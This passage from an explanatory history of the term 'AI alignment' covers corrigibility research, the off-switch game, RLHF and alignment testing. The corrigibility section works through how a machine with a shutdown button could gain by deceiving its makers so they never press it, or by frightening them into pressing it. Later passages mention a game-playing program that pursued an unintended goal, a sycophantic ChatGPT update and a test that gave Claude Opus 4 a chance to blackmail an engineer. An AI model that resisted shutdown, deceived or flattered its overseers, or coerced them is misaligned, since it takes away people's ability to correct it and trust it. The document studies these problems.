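- letting it explore without doing damage;
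- keeping it reliable in situations unlike its training.

A researcher could work on any of these without having an opinion on the Singularity, and could test the results on existing programs. That probably did more to make the subject respectable than any argument about the distant future. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in the same year.

### A machine that lets people switch it off

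Meanwhile MIRI was trying to state the old difficulty about the off switch precisely enough for mathematicians to work on it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a machine as "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or turn it off. The paper studies a machine with a shutdown button. Its makers give it two scoring rules, $U_N$ for its normal work and $U_S$ for shutting down. The machine follows $U_S$ only if someone presses the button.

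The trouble is that it can influence whether anyone does. Suppose the machine expects 100 points from its normal work and there is a 20% chance that its makers will press the button. If shutting down is worth 10 points, leaving them alone is worth

$$0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 10 = 82$$

If the machine deceives people so that they never press the shutdown button, it loses 5 points of work but still gets 95, so it deceives them. If shutting down is worth 200 points, leaving people alone yields 120 and getting the button pressed yields 200, so the machine would do better to frighten them into pressing it.

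The two cases balance if shutting down is worth exactly as much as carrying on. Since the machine's prospects keep changing, Soares and colleagues examined a correction, devised by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford, that is recalculated for each action $a$ the machine might take. If someone presses the button, the machine gets its $U_S$ score plus

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a]$$

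where $E$ means the expected score. The first term pays the machine for the work it will miss, and the second takes away what it expects to get from shutting down. It then expects the same total either way, and won't give up even a fraction of a point to change the chance of being shut down.

This causes two new problems. First, the machine won't give up even a fraction of a point to make sure that the other machines it builds obey the button. Second, it treats pressing the button as a way to avoid bad luck. Suppose a coin toss will give the machine 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. If it just watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score "if not pressed" is 10, and the correction gives the machine 10 points after tails as well.

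Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was wide open. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that they ran workshops on it with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and that nobody came up with a really good idea.

Researchers at Berkeley preferred to make the machine uncertain about its goal, an idea Yudkowsky had suggested in 2001. In their "off-switch game", a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it does 10 worth of harm. Acting is then worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth nothing. If the person always chooses correctly, letting them decide is worth 6, because they will stop the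 robot whenever the action would do harm. If they choose wrongly more than 40% of the time, the robot does better by acting without asking.

*Corrigibility* had already objected to relying on uncertainty. A machine built to find out what satisfies people and then provide it might discover that drugs work best. It would be unsure which drug to use but sure of its method, and it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off. The objection is sound when the makers have made an earlier mistake in specifying how the machine should learn what people want, but it doesn't show that uncertainty is useless.

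### Who named it?

Economists had long talked about aligning the interests of an agent, such as a salesman, with those of a principal, such as the firm that employs him, for example by paying commission. In *User-agent value alignment*, Shapiro and Schachter (2002) applied this idea to a person and a machine that perceives the world differently from the person and can do only a few things. They set out conditions under which the person could trust the machine, and proved that it is always possible to create those conditions. The paper contains the earliest known use of "value alignment" for the relation between a user and an AI system, but few people cited it.

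The name that caught on dates from a few weeks in late 2014:

- On 18 October, MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced *Corrigibility* as a new problem area in "Friendly AI research", Yudkowsky's older name.
- On 23 October, drafts of MIRI's research agenda still used "Friendly AI".
- On 14 November, Russell published a comment on the website Edge that referred to "the value alignment problem".
- By 20 November, the MIRI drafts had changed to "aligned AI".
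- In December, MIRI published the agenda, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, as "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests".

The dates of the drafts come from a member of MIRI in *When was the term AI alignment coined*, an online discussion.

*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) also explains why the problem is hard. A machine whose objective depends on only some of the things it can affect will often push the others to extreme values if that helps even slightly. If a driverless taxi is told only to reach the airport as fast as possible, nothing in its objective keeps it from making its passenger sick or endangering other people. Wiener's bottle factory is another example. Russell concluded, in a passage that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute also quoted, that AI researchers should change their goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human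 values". He thought even fairly simple machines would need this if they worked among people.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares instead credit the 2014 *Corrigibility* paper with introducing the term "AI alignment problem". The version that they and their co-authors presented in January 2015 uses "aligned" twice, once about a system's interests and once about its programmers' motivations, but never "alignment problem". An earlier draft could have been different, but the abstract that MIRI published in October 2014 is the same as the later one and doesn't use the term. They may well be thinking of the research agenda, which came out between the two versions.

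The same MIRI member remembers Russell suggesting the term "value alignment" to the institute in 2014, before anyone had used it in public. MIRI shortened it to "alignment" because learning people's values was only part of the problem. But another participant in *When was the term AI alignment coined* asked Russell about the name at a public event, and Russell said he had not coined it. Both accounts could be true if he meant the shorter name, or if he had picked up the longer one from someone else.

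On the surviving evidence, Shapiro and Schachter were the first to use "value alignment", Russell was the first to use "the value alignment problem" publicly in its present sense, and MIRI was the first to put "aligning" in the title of a research programme. Nobody has established who first wrote the exact words "AI alignment problem".

MIRI's version is the one that spread. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, another online discussion, records its spread to a newsletter and a research forum in 2018. Russell himself switched to "provably beneficial AI" and then to "the problem of control", which is in the subtitle of *Human Compatible*.

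### What "alignment" came to mean

People soon noticed that the phrase didn't specify whose values a machine should be aligned with. *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017), a post on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, objected that Russell had written about the values of the human race, but that AI researchers, when pressed, usually meant the user's values. A user's wants are preferences, which may be bad.

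Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2018) attributed the problem to differences between the reward function a designer writes and what the people concerned value. They compared this function to a contract. No contract covers everything, but people fill the gaps with common sense, custom and, if necessary, a judge. A builder knows not to block the neighbour's drive even if the contract doesn't forbid it, but a machine that works only from its reward function has no way of knowing this.

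In April 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a narrower definition of alignment. An AI system A is aligned with a person H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." An assistant that books the wrong train because it misread the timetable is aligned but incompetent, while one that books a more expensive train because the railway pays it commission isn't aligned. The definition therefore excludes errors and covers misstated goals, divided loyalty and aims of the system's own. It is useful because people can make a machine more competent without making it better intentioned. But applying it requires knowing what a machine is trying to do, which its behaviour may not show.

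Experiments soon showed that this was more than a philosophical worry. Researchers trained a program on a video game in which it earned its reward by reaching a coin, always placed at the far right of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. The reward had been correct, but the program had learned a different goal that had earned just as much in training. Researchers call this a failure of inner alignment, and use "outer alignment" for the older problem of choosing the right reward. The program was harmless, but it was a real example of a machine with an aim nobody had given it, which until then had existed mainly in fiction.

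The American writer Brian Christian broadened the meaning again in *The Alignment Problem* (2020). He discussed superintelligence, but also software that courts used to predict who would reoffend and image programs that failed to recognise some people's faces properly. He saw these too as machines that had learned something their makers did not intend. In the same year Russell and Norvig moved alignment to the front of their textbook. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an online post about the fourth edition, it is now in the introductory material, under the heading "Beneficial machines".

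The training of chatbots turned alignment into an everyday engineering task. In January 2022 OpenAI described how it had made its language model GPT-3 follow instructions:

1. People wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. The model produced several answers to each of many other requests, and people ranked them.
3. A second model, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score that predicted the rankings.
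4. The first model learned by reinforcement to write answers that scored well.

The third step uses a simple formula. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. This method is a practical development of Ng and Russell's work on inferring a reward from behaviour. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

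OpenAI called this "aligning" the model, and other companies copied both the method and the word. But a model trained on people's approval learns what they approve of, including flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that praised users' bad ideas, and blamed the problem partly on giving too much weight to users' immediate reactions. *Value Alignment* (Hu, 2026), a set of slides for a Stanford course, uses sycophancy to show that doing what people "really want" can mean doing what they intend, what they prefer, or what is in their best interest. The slides add a fourth possibility, doing what is morally right, because an assistant that satisfies its user can still harm somebody else.

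Some people in AI safety dislike how broadly the word "alignment" is now used. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* argues that people coined it for one hard technical problem, building a system you can safely trust not to act against you, and that its different uses now cause dangerous confusion. The history is only partly right, since the 2002 paper was about ordinary software agents, but the complaint is reasonable. A company can truthfully call a chatbot better aligned because it is more polite, without learning anything about whether a much more capable system would accept being switched off.

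Developers now also test models for alignment before releasing them, as Anthropic did when it gave Claude Opus 4 the chance to blackmail an engineer. In these tests, developers treat alignment as something they can measure, whereas Yudkowsky and Bostrom had written about a single choice of goal that would be right or wrong forever.

| Date | Who | Wording of the problem | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
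| 1960 | Wiener | "the purpose put into the machine" | A learning machine may be too fast to correct |
| 1965 | Good | "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" | Machines that design better machines |
| 1994 | Weld and Etzioni | "The First Law of Robotics" | Constraints that a working planner could check |
| 2001 | Yudkowsky | "Friendly AI" | A design for a machine that would improve itself |
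| 2002 | Shapiro and Schachter | "User-agent value alignment" | The word itself, borrowed from economics |
| 2008 | Omohundro | "The Basic AI Drives" | An argument from decision theory about self-preservation |
| 2014 | Bostrom | "the control problem" | A book-length treatment that reached the public |
| November 2014 | Russell | "the value alignment problem" | A leading AI researcher made it a task for the whole field |
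| December 2014 | Soares and Fallenstein | "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests" | A mathematical research programme under that name |
| 2016 | Amodei and colleagues | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" | Problems that researchers could test on existing systems |
| 2018 | Christiano | "trying to do what H wants it to do" | A distinction between intentions and competence |
| 2020 | Christian | "The Alignment Problem" | Unfair decisions by software already in use |
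| 2022 | OpenAI | "Aligning language models to follow instructions" | A routine stage in training a commercial product |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Sycophancy | A developer withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered its users |
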